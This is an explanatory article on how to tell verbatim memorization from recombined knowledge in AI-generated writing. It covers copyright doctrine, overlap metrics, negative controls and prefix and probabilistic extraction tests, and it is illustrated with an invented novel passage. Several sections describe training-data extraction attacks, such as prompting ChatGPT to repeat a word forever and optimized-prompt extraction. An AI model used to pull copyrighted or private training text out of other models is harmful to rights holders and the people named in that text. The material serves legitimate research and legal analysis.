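# How to tell memorized text from recombined knowledge in long AI-generated writing

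## What has to be told apart

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text, much of it under copyright. When it writes a long story, a news article or a summary, some sentences may repeat word for word a passage it stored during training. Others combine facts, conventions and turns of phrase it picked up from thousands of texts. Readers usually cannot tell the two apart, but copyright law treats them very differently.

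Courts now have to tell memorized text from recombined knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a briefing for the US Congress updated in November 2026, cites a count of over 150 US lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies. Most challenge the training itself, but some also cite outputs. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over outputs that closely followed its articles for hundreds of words. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay that explains the technology to lawyers, reproduce one of these outputs, a near copy of an article on New York taxi medallions. OpenAI's GPT-4 dropped the word "signature", changed "cabs" to "medallions", left out a paragraph, and otherwise kept nearly everything. Copying this extensive is hard to dispute, but there is much more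 room for argument when an output shares only a phrase or a familiar plot with a source.

### How a model produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; on average a token is about three quarters of an English word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales gives "time" a very high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. It repeats this step several thousand times to produce a ten-page story.

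Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Most products instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a prompt might produce a memorized passage one time in ten.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token in a 60-token passage (about 45 words) a probability of 0.5, which is already high, it will produce the full passage about once in a billion billion tries. If it gives each one 0.99, it will produce the passage more than half the time. Fluency alone does not account for probabilities that high on every token.

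These probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. It doesn't sort what the model learns. The model learns the date of an eruption, the way fairy tales begin, a novelist's rhythm and the exact first sentence of a novel in the same way, by making small changes to the same numbers so that some next tokens become more likely. Unlike a computer's file system, which gives each file its own place and keeps an index, the weights store things in partial and overlapping ways with no index, as Cooper and Grimmelmann explain.

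AI companies often say that their models learn only "patterns". This is true, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because a specific sequence of words is also a pattern. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of the opening of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, where "regarded" comes straight after "widely". A model that learns enough patterns of this kind has memorized the book.

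Experiments support the view that memorized text and other knowledge share storage in a model. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that removing the directions in the weights that a model used for reciting text also impaired its arithmetic and recall of facts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews work suggesting that a memorized paragraph isn't stored in one place, but depends on many triggers entangled with general language ability. So nobody can look up whether a novel is stored in a model's weights, and the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour.

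### A passage and three outputs

Suppose a novel, invented for this purpose, contains this scene, set near Mount Vesuvius around 1750:

> Tommaso carried the scroll up from the tunnel in his hat, as another man might carry eggs. His brother wanted to read the first line before supper, so they slid a butter knife under the edge. The philosopher's scroll had survived seventeen centuries, and it fell apart in their laps. The dog sneezed black all evening and could not be comforted.

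A user who has never mentioned the novel asks a model for a short scene in which workmen near Vesuvius find an ancient scroll. Output A repeats the last 45 words of the passage without a change:

> Tommaso brought it home wrapped in a shirt. His brother wanted the first line read before supper. So they slid a butter knife under the edge, and the philosopher who had waited seventeen centuries came apart in their laps. The dog sneezed black all evening.

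Output B tells the same events in the same order. The longest run of words it shares with the novel is "would not".

> Pietro climbed out of the diggings, cradling his find in a cap like something that might hatch. Gennaro, who was older, would not sit down to eat until he knew how the text began. They worked a kitchen knife under the outer layer. The old thinker's book crumbled over their knees, and their dog snorted soot and whined until bedtime.

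Output C has only the history in common with the novel:

> The labourers took it for charcoal. Signora Rinaldi, who kept the excavation's accounts, turned the lump to the window and found letters on it. Vesuvius had buried it in the year 79. She locked it away unopened, because the last roll had fallen to ash when the antiquaries tried to unwind it.

The historical details are true. The eruption of 79 CE buried a store of papyrus scrolls, diggers found them about 275 years ago, and the scrolls were so fragile that they would collapse into ash if opened.

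### What copyright protects in the scene

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular wording, selection and arrangement an author chose. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any idea, procedure, process, system, concept, principle or discovery, however the author describes it. Facts are unprotected for the same reason. In *Nash v. CBS* (1990), a writer claimed that a television show had taken his historical research on the gangster John Dillinger. The court held that he owned his telling of the history, but not the facts or his theories about them. Anyone may therefore write about the eruption, the buried scrolls and their fragility.

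Copyright does not protect the bare idea of a treasure that impatience destroys. Nor does it protect stock scenes, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. These are incidents so customary in a genre that any writer would use them, such as a workman climbing out of a tunnel with something under his arm. Names, titles, short phrases and an author's general style are also unprotected. A court strips out all this material before it compares two works, a step called filtration. In the scroll scene, that leaves the wording and, arguably, the chosen details and their order (the hat and the eggs, the butter knife, the dog).

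The scope of protection depends on how much remains. A news report that mostly conveys facts has thin protection, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes it. A novel full of invented characters and events has thick protection, which can cover a retelling in other words. Output B could therefore infringe even though it avoids the novel's sentences, but whether one short scene would be enough is a matter of judgment. Output C is safe.

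A copyright plaintiff in the United States has to prove both actual copying and substantial similarity. Actual copying means that the later text derives from the earlier one and was not created independently. Plaintiffs often prove this indirectly, by showing access to the work, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that evidence that an AI model was trained on the work might show access. Substantial similarity means that the copy takes enough protected expression to infringe. Courts have described this test in several ways, including whether two works share a "total concept and feel", and they weigh the importance of the copied part as well as its size.

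Length is a poor guide to whether copying a phrase infringes copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two cases. One court found that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" had no copyright protection.

Either element can be present without the other. A model may have trained on the scroll novel and still produce output C, in which case access is certain but the output takes nothing protected. A stranger who wrote the same 45 words independently would have copied nothing. A defendant who loses on both points can still argue fair use, the US doctrine that excuses some unauthorized copying.

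### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation

The technical terms do not correspond to the legal ones. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user wanted. It is also extraction if the user was trying to get the copy. If the model behind output A trained on the novel and memorized the passage, output A is regurgitation but not extraction, because the user asked only for a scene about a scroll. A user who typed in the sentence about the hat and the eggs to get the rest of the passage would be extracting it.

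A model memorizes text during training and keeps it in its weights even if no prompt ever draws it out. In 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while, the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it training data, including a near-exact copy of a biography of the fantasy author Holly Black. ChatGPT had memorized this text before anyone found a prompt that revealed it, so an extraction test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has memorized nothing.

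This definition is deliberately narrow. ChatGPT's image generator drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character was recognizable, but no training image showed such an event, so Cooper and Grimmelmann class the picture as generalization. Output B falls outside the definition in the same way.

Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. In their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition of memorization. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization from factual memorization, where the content returns in entirely different words, and from stylistic memorization, where only surface habits return. By that usage even output C could count as memorized, although it takes nothing that copyright protects. When a study reports that a model "memorized"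 a work, it helps to check which kind of memorization the researchers measured.

### The case against equating memorization with infringement

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues go further and argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for copyright infringement. The team includes researchers from both law and computer science.

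Memorization is not sufficient for copyright risk, they argue, because copyright doesn't protect much of what models memorize. Phone numbers, book titles, characters' names and common idioms all show up in memorization tests, and counting them overstates the risk. Memorization is not necessary either, because a model can reproduce protected expression that it never stored as a text or an image. For example, an image model can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that no training picture contains. For the same reason, a test that looks for the novel's wording scores output B at zero.

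Haviv and colleagues' remaining reasons concern extraction. A PDF reader can open any PDF without knowing what is in it, but a researcher who extracts a book from a model usually has the book already. An earlier study, for example, got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by prompting it with passages from the same book. They compare this to restoring a deleted file from a hard drive with prior knowledge and a lot of effort, or to reconstructing a picture from a scan of the brain of someone who saw it, which nobody takes to mean that the brain contains a copy. They add that US courts usually look for a deliberate act by whoever makes a copy. In *Cablevision*, the court held that the subscribers who chose which programmes to record, not the company running the equipment, made the recordings. Mathematical proofs show that some learning tasks require a model to retain information about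 its training data, but they cannot show whether that information is expression or fact.

The arguments about unprotected content and about paraphrase seem right, and Cooper and Grimmelmann make much the same point when they note that a model might regurgitate an alphabetical list of the fifty states and no one could sue over it. The arguments about extraction are stronger on whether the weights are themselves a copy in the legal sense than on where output A came from. If someone gives a model the first half of a paragraph and a long second half comes back intact, the second half had to come from the weights. This differs from the economist Tyler Cowen's joke that a toothpick contains today's *New York Times* if you measure it in exactly the right way, because there the measurement supplies all of the information.

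Haviv and colleagues propose that evaluators ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work. The last question is the hardest to answer because a match can have several causes.

### Five explanations for a match

The simplest explanation for a match with existing text is chance, which stock phrases make more likely. English is predictable enough that two writers will eventually both use "before supper". Researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT also found the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but" in both its output and a training set, and judged the match probably accidental. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that each added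 word multiplies the ways a sentence could have gone, so the odds of an accidental match fall steeply with length.

Text in the output can also come from the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and it did so perfectly. It also perfectly repeated a parody they wrote about spices and a Starlight Diner, which it could not have seen before. The prompt's contribution can be much less obvious than this. A user who pastes in a detailed summary of a chapter supplies the names, the events, their order and often some of the exact words.

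Two texts can also share a source. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model that trained on Poe and never on the prequel will still match those lines. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could complete sequences after exact copies were removed from its training data. The researchers trained a model, collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete from the first, deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them, because near-duplicates and shorter overlapping pieces remained in the data and some sequences were simple patterns, such as counting. When the researchers also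 deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent. Similarly, if a popular review quoted the passage from the scroll novel, a model's reproducing the novelist's words would not prove that the developer had trained on the book.

Retrieval is easy to overlook because the user may never see it happen. Many AI products search the web or a document store when a question comes in and add the results to the model's input. The model can then quote an article published that morning, after its training ended. The quotation looks exactly like regurgitated training data, but it is not evidence that the model memorized the text. The service's operator can check the logs to see whether a search took place, but an outsider with only a screenshot cannot.

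The fifth explanation is memorization of the work itself, which becomes more convincing as the other four are ruled out. The case for it is good in Output A. The request contained none of the wording, and 45 words ending in an inconsolable dog do not recur by accident, so the remaining explanations are a quoted copy, retrieval or memorization. Output B is less clear. A scroll that crumbles when somebody tries to open it follows almost directly from the historical facts, but a cap held like a nest and a dog sneezing soot do not.

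### False positives and negative controls

A false positive is a match that a researcher counts as memorization but that has another cause. To find out how often a test produces false positives, researchers run a negative control, which applies the same test to text the model cannot have trained on, such as a book published after the training data ended. Any memorization found there is an error. The parody about spices was a small negative control. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most of the field would rather miss real cases of memorization than report false ones.

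Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* why a test for memorization needs a control. They gave OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set, and checked whether it continued with the exact next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54 percent. They then ran the same test on a control set of 5,000 passages from entries dated after training had ended, and about 1.84 percent matched. About a quarter of the apparent memorization rate would therefore be expected even for text the model had never seen. When they asked for the next 50 tokens, 0.74 percent of the training passages matched, but only one control passage did, and it turned out to contain text the model had probably seen.

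Cooper and colleagues also tested a published method that searches for an optimized prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method had worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take, which looked like evidence of memorization. Using Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, they extracted both the Gretzky line and a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The model could not have memorized a remark made after its release, so success with this method doesn't show that it memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

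A control should match the text under test in source, genre, length and format, and all of it must be new. *Sunrise on the Reaping* met that last condition only after the researchers removed the passages of Poe. Sometimes no close match can exist. Because there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, a researcher who tests for Holmes has to use other recent mysteries and say so. An error rate also can't settle any single case. A quarter of the short Wikipedia matches are suspect, but that figure doesn't show which ones. For output A, the natural control would be the same novelist's next book, provided it came out after the model's training data ended. If the same kind of request also produced 45-word runs from that book, something other than memorization would have to be the cause.

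## Counting shared words

The most direct evidence that an output came from a particular work is shared wording. A computer can count shared words in several ways, which give different results for the same pair of texts.

### Runs, subsequences and edits

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "they slid a butter knife" is a 5-gram. A text of w words contains w − n + 1 of them, because a new one starts at every word until too few words are left. The 45 words of output A therefore contain 41 5-grams. N-gram overlap is the share that also occurs in the source:

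> n-gram overlap = n-grams of the output that occur in the source ÷ all n-grams of the output

With capitals and punctuation ignored, 13 of the 5-grams in output A, out of 41 (32 percent), also occur in the scroll passage. Outputs B and C share no 5-grams with the passage.

The longest common run is the longest unbroken string of words that both texts contain. In output A it is "before supper so they slid a butter knife under the edge", which is 11 words. Coverage is the share of a text's words that lie inside a matching run of at least N words. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) uses coverage to measure how much of a song or book appears in a large collection of web text. It counts only runs of five words or more because shorter ones often match by coincidence. Output A has a second run of 10 words, from "apart" to "evening", so its five-word coverage is 21 words out of 45, or 47 percent.

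One changed word is enough to cut a run in two. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers devised for grading automatic summaries, allows for interruptions. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, whatever stands between them. If that list has L words, the output has m words and the source has n, then:

> ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n)

Identical texts score 1. Output A shares 33 words, in the same order, with the novel's 61-word passage, so it scores 66 ÷ 106, or 0.62.

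Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It works well for near-exact copies. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 1 13B with the start of a sentence about Tom and Daisy from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's most probable continuation matched the book except that it ended in an ellipsis instead of a full stop. An exact-match test counts this as a failure, even though the edit distance is only 1.

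Ten word edits turn the 39 words of the novel from "His brother" to "all evening" into the last 37 words of output A. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, convert such a count into an edit similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Here that gives 1 − 10/39, or 0.74. They treat two documents as near-duplicates when their similarity is above 0.8, so output A would fall just below the threshold.

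| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 45 | 60 | 52 |
| Longest common run | 11 words | 3 words | 1 word |
| 5-gram overlap | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Longest common subsequence | 33 words | 15 words | 8 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The counts show that two earlier descriptions were inaccurate. Output A is a lightly edited copy of the novel's last sentences, not an exact one, and the longest run of words that output B shares with the novel is "knife under the".

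B scores higher than C on ROUGE-L, but the gap is hard to interpret. C's 0.14 comes entirely from words like "the", "to" and "it", which appear in the same order in almost any two English paragraphs. B's 15 matching words are mostly of the same kind, though they include "knife" and "dog". A score of 0.25 could come from a retelling or from two unrelated kitchen scenes.

### Why length matters

Suppose two people independently write similar scenes, and at each word the second writer has a one in four chance of picking the same word as the first. The chance of five matches in a row is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, and each extra word divides it by four. The table gives the chances for this case and for two kinds of more predictable writing.

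| Chance of picking the same next word | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 37 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 19 billion trillion |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 137 billion |
| 9 in 10 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 2% |

These odds apply to a single pair of starting points, but a 5,000-word story and a 100,000-word novel have 500 million pairs. If every pair had the odds in the top row, accidental five-word matches would be routine, but an accidental 37-word match would turn up in only about one in 38 trillion such comparisons. Using the top row for every pair greatly overstates the chance of a match, because most pairs come from unrelated scenes.

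The calculation assumes that each word is chosen independently with the same odds, but real word choices depend on the words before them. After "once upon a", the next word is almost certainly "time", whereas no obvious word follows "the dog sneezed". Proverbs, legal disclaimers and standard instructions belong in the bottom row, where even 37 words can match by accident. The calculation also doesn't account for two writers copying the same third text.

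Researchers usually require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 words, before they call text extracted training data. The threshold comes from Lee and colleagues, who were removing duplicate text from training sets and had to decide how long a repeated string must be to count as a real duplicate. For each length, they plotted how often a string of that length appeared more than once in a dataset. The curve bent at about 10 tokens. They checked 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled that length to leave a very large margin for error.

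Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reached the same 50-token threshold by a different method. They looked at news articles written after the creation of RedPajama, the largest public training set they used, and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations. They also doubled their figure to be safe. The convention therefore rests on two modest checks and a deliberate safety margin. Fifty tokens is not a sharp cutoff, and a 30-token match to a distinctive sentence is still good evidence of memorization.

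Under the convention, output A would not count as memorized, because its longest run is 11 words. Yet A contains two long runs from the same paragraph, in the same order, and the second includes the unusual detail of a dog sneezing black. Cooper accepts that short matches could add up to valid evidence if a negative control showed how many appear by accident, but he disputes a published metric that counts runs of only five words.

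### Searching a whole training set

All of this assumes that someone already suspects a particular book. Otherwise, to find out where an output's wording might have come from, a researcher has to compare it with everything the model trained on, which can be trillions of words. Scanning it all for every query would take far too long, so the search uses an index called a suffix array.

Lee and colleagues use the word "banana" to explain the idea. Its suffixes, which each run from one of its letters to the end, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana" in alphabetical order. The suffix array records where each one starts: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Any string that occurs in the word must be the beginning of some suffix, and alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same beginning side by side. To find "ana", a program checks the middle of the list, sees whether "ana" comes earlier or later,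 and repeats this on the remaining half, as a person does with a dictionary. It finds both occurrences next to each other. Searching a training set of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 halvings.

Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024, builds such an index for very large collections of text and keeps it on fast disks. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses it to trace the answers of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models to their training data. The largest of the three models it covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents. For each token of an answer, OLMoTrace looks up the text that starts there. If the full text isn't in the index, one of the entries next to where it would appear in the sorted list shares the longest beginning with it, so one lookup per token finds the longest match.

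An answer of a few hundred tokens produces many matches, most of them uninteresting. OLMoTrace keeps the least likely ones, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It estimates how likely a match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long matches and those with rare words score as less likely. During development, Liu and colleagues tried keeping the longest matches instead, but the documents they retrieved were less relevant. For each match, the program then retrieves up to ten documents, which it ranks by their similarity to the whole conversation. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens took about four and a half seconds.

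In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the search matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the retrieved document caused the output. The phrase in the fan fiction may well be a quotation from another text, and it is short enough that the model could have put it together without drawing on either one.

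The length of a match depends on how the search treats capitals and punctuation. In an index of exact text, the 11-word run in output A shrinks to eight, because the novel has "so" in lower case and a full stop after "edge". In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched for up to three versions of each text, with different styles of quotation marks and dashes, and kept the longest match.

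The larger limitation is that most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers who study commercial models search a large sample of the web instead. They miss anything the developer obtained elsewhere, and a match shows only that the text was publicly available to train on.

### What people write on the same prompts

Even a complete search does not show how much matching text is normal. In their RAVEN study, *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, which first appeared in 2021, McCoy and others compared text from language models with human writing the models had not seen. They measured novelty, meaning how much of a text does not occur in the model's training set. The models' text was less novel than the human writing in small-scale structure, such as which words go together, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. Even so, the models sometimes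 duplicated passages more than 1,000 words long.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, asked the same question about chatbots in ordinary use. They wrote or collected 3,696 harmless prompts for 15 tasks, including short stories, tutorials, film reviews and recommendation letters, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They then searched for the answers in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Their overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters that fall inside a string of at least 50 characters found word for word in that web text. Fifty characters, unlike 50 tokens, is only eight or ten words. They also discounted any text the model could have copied from the prompt.

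The average overlap rate ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to over 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles reached 27 percent. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes without being asked to recite anything.

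For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected human answers to some of the same tasks: stories from a Reddit writing forum, explanations from another Reddit forum, and 4,388 film reviews. All were posted after the models were trained, and none appeared in the web text the researchers searched. The median human overlap rate was zero on every task. The models' average was higher than the human average for stories and explanations, but not for film reviews, where people averaged more than 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 human reviews with at least 80 percent overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

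In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) compared models with professional authors instead. They define L-uniqueness as the share of a text's words that don't belong to any run of L or more words found on the web. If the scroll passage were the entire web, 53 percent of output A would be unique at L = 5, 76 percent at L = 11, and all of it at L = 12. The Creativity Index adds up these percentages over a range of lengths, so text that shares only short runs with the web scores higher than text that shares long runs.

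Lu and colleagues gave each model the opening sentence of a novel, poem or speech and asked it to write several paragraphs. They searched about 900 million web documents for matches, after excluding any that copied or quoted the human work being tested. The human authors' index was 52 percent higher than the models' for novels, 31 percent higher for poems and 115 percent higher for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. The models' matches were concentrated in fewer documents. It took an average of 13 documents to reduce L-uniqueness below 50 percent for a machine-written text and 41 for a human one.

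These comparisons make an overlap score easier to interpret. A tutorial on web servers might have ten percent overlap only because there are few ways to write the commands, in which case human tutorials would have similar overlap. If human writing on the same task overlaps much less, the task can't fully explain the score.

The excess still doesn't show that the model memorized a particular work. A model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so it may have more stock phrases available. Lu and colleagues note that a matching fragment may occur in many documents, including some outside the collection they searched. Aerni and colleagues came closer to isolating memorization by asking the same models for news articles about real events from before and after the end of the models' training. Overlap was nearly twice as high for the earlier events. Since the genre and the models were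 the same, training on reports of those events is the most likely reason for most of the difference.

A badly chosen human baseline can make people seem to repeat more existing text than models do. When Anand and colleagues measured overlap with a large index of web text, the human writing overlapped most. In creative fiction, runs of ten or more matching words covered 68 percent of the human text, 26 percent of the text from base models, which have had no training as assistants, and 12 percent of the text from chatbots made from those models. But the human stories came from Reddit, which was also indexed, and much of the human text matched its own copy in the index. The human figures therefore don't show how much people normally repeat. Anand and colleagues were studying how training as an assistant changes a model's style, and they acknowledge that the gap was widest where the index covered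 the sources most closely.

The choice of writer also affects the number of matches, because authors reuse favourite phrases. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared two sets of reviews by the same human writers on different topics and found 58 exact matches between them. If a phrase in output A also occurred in the novelist's earlier books, the match would be weaker evidence of which book the model had learned it from.

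### Ordinary prompts and complete training data

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) removes the earlier studies' uncertainty about what the models trained on. It used three models with public training data, including the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 32B, and checked every output against the full set. Some prompts were the first 50 tokens of a training document, the standard way of trying to extract the rest. Others were ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training data, or a single common word. It also ran the models with no prompt.

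Prompting with ordinary sentences produced much less copying than prompting with the openings of training documents. The average longest match was 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32. At most 0.03 percent of responses to ordinary sentences were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in the training data, compared with 0.14 to 0.52 percent of responses to document openings. These are base models, so the figures don't carry over directly to chatbots, but they support the view that a person who asks for a story seldom gets a long copied passage.

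In three of the four combinations of model and training set, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with no prompt or a single word as they did with the document openings. Most of the copied text was software licences, code and page templates that occurred many times in the data.

### Where overlap goes wrong

Text of this kind is the main source of misleading matches, and a minimum match length doesn't filter it out. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence of advice about wedding designs 61,036 times in a single web dataset. A model that reproduced it would easily pass the 50-token test. The model would certainly have memorized the sentence, but the match couldn't be traced to any one page.

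Quotations cause the same difficulty. Aerni and colleagues often found statements from news interviews among the matching strings, and the models didn't always name the right speaker. If a newspaper finds quotations from its article in an output, the matching words came from the person interviewed. Matches in mathematical working are even less informative. OLMo's solution to a competition problem included a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Liu and colleagues found that line word for word in the training data, but any student who solved the problem correctly might write it.

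Counts of shared words can mislead unless someone also reads the matches. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested whether models that had seen only the title and abstract of a research paper were reproducing the rest of it from memory. The test counted shared runs of 8 and 13 words, left out any that also appeared in the abstract, and used an unrelated paper to estimate how much would match by chance. For several of the models, the longest shared runs were entries in reference lists and a table of dataset statistics.

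Overlap also misses copying that changes the words, which is why output B scores zero on 5-grams. Turning the novel's passage into output B would take at least 46 word edits, about as many as an unrelated paragraph would need. A search that accepts close paraphrases can catch some of this copying. When Lu and colleagues counted runs of words with similar meanings as matches, the human lead over the models in novel writing grew from 52 to 103 percent, which suggests that some of the models' apparently new phrases were close to existing ones. But this kind of search can also flag phrases that weren't copied, because two writers describing the same event will often use similar phrases.

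Renaming the variables and functions in copied code can be enough to hide its source from a search for matching text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code changed in this way. Each new name broke the run of matching tokens. Seven-token snippets were often short enough to avoid the new names, but in longer ones the search found only fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

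A low overlap score also doesn't show that a text is original in any sense that matters to a reader. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction, half by people and half by models, and collected 8,618 ratings. For the quarter of expressions least like anything in the training data, about 91 percent of the ratings did not call the expression creative. Many of these expressions were merely odd, such as a blessing whispered so that it "embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the expressions that the writers did find creative were more ordinary than average in their wording. One came from a human story: "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." Every short run of words in it is common, so a search for rare phrases would miss it.

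## Testing whether a model can reproduce a book

Counting shared words starts with an output and looks for its source, but a researcher who already suspects that a model memorized a particular book can start with the book and test how much of it the model can reproduce. The scroll novel's author could run this test without waiting for something like output A to turn up.

### Giving the model the first half

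The standard method is a prefix test, which researchers call discoverable extraction. They take 100 tokens from the book, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix). Fifty tokens is the usual minimum for claiming extraction. In the scroll novel, the prefix could be the first two sentences of the passage, ending with the butter knife. The model would then have to produce roughly the next 37 words, which cover the scroll falling apart, the dog and the beginning of the next paragraph.

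The basic test uses greedy decoding and counts only an exact match with the book's text. It suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot given half a paragraph tends to reply to it instead.

Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no result, which can depend on a single token. Suppose a novel's next word after "it fell apart in their" is "laps", but a model gives "hands" a probability of 0.46 and "laps" 0.45. The model is practically certain of every other word in the suffix. Greedy decoding always picks "hands", so the researcher records a failure. But a product that samples tokens according to their probabilities would reproduce the suffix exactly about 45% of the time.

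### The probability of a passage

Probabilistic extraction measures that 45 percent directly. As with any passage, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

> P(suffix) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the suffix after the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second token after the prefix and the first token, and so on. The researcher runs the model once over all 100 tokens, without generating any text, and multiplies the probabilities it gave to the suffix tokens. This requires access to the probabilities, so in practice it works on open-weight models.

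Small differences in per-token probability produce large differences over 50 tokens. The table uses the geometric mean, the single value that would give the same product if every token had it.

| Average probability per token | Chance of the exact 50 tokens | Tries needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6 | about 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 200 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
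| 0.8 | 0.00001 | 70,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.000000000000001 | about a million billion |

The result is a rate, whereas the greedy test gives only a yes or no. A passage with a probability of 0.5 should appear about once in two tries, and one with a probability of 0.002 about once in 500, though a researcher might count both as extracted.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001. The probability is calculated for top-k sampling with k set to 40, a common way of generating text. At each step, the program keeps only the 40 most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one. A suffix that contains any token outside the top 40 therefore has a probability of zero.

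### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Earlier studies mostly tested random samples from a training set and reported an average. Cooper and colleagues tested particular books, because a copyright claim concerns a particular book. They test 100-token passages from the start of a book to its end, beginning a new passage every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability clears a chosen threshold.

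The 2026 version of the study applies this to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

Here is the coverage of two of the books. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in that case.

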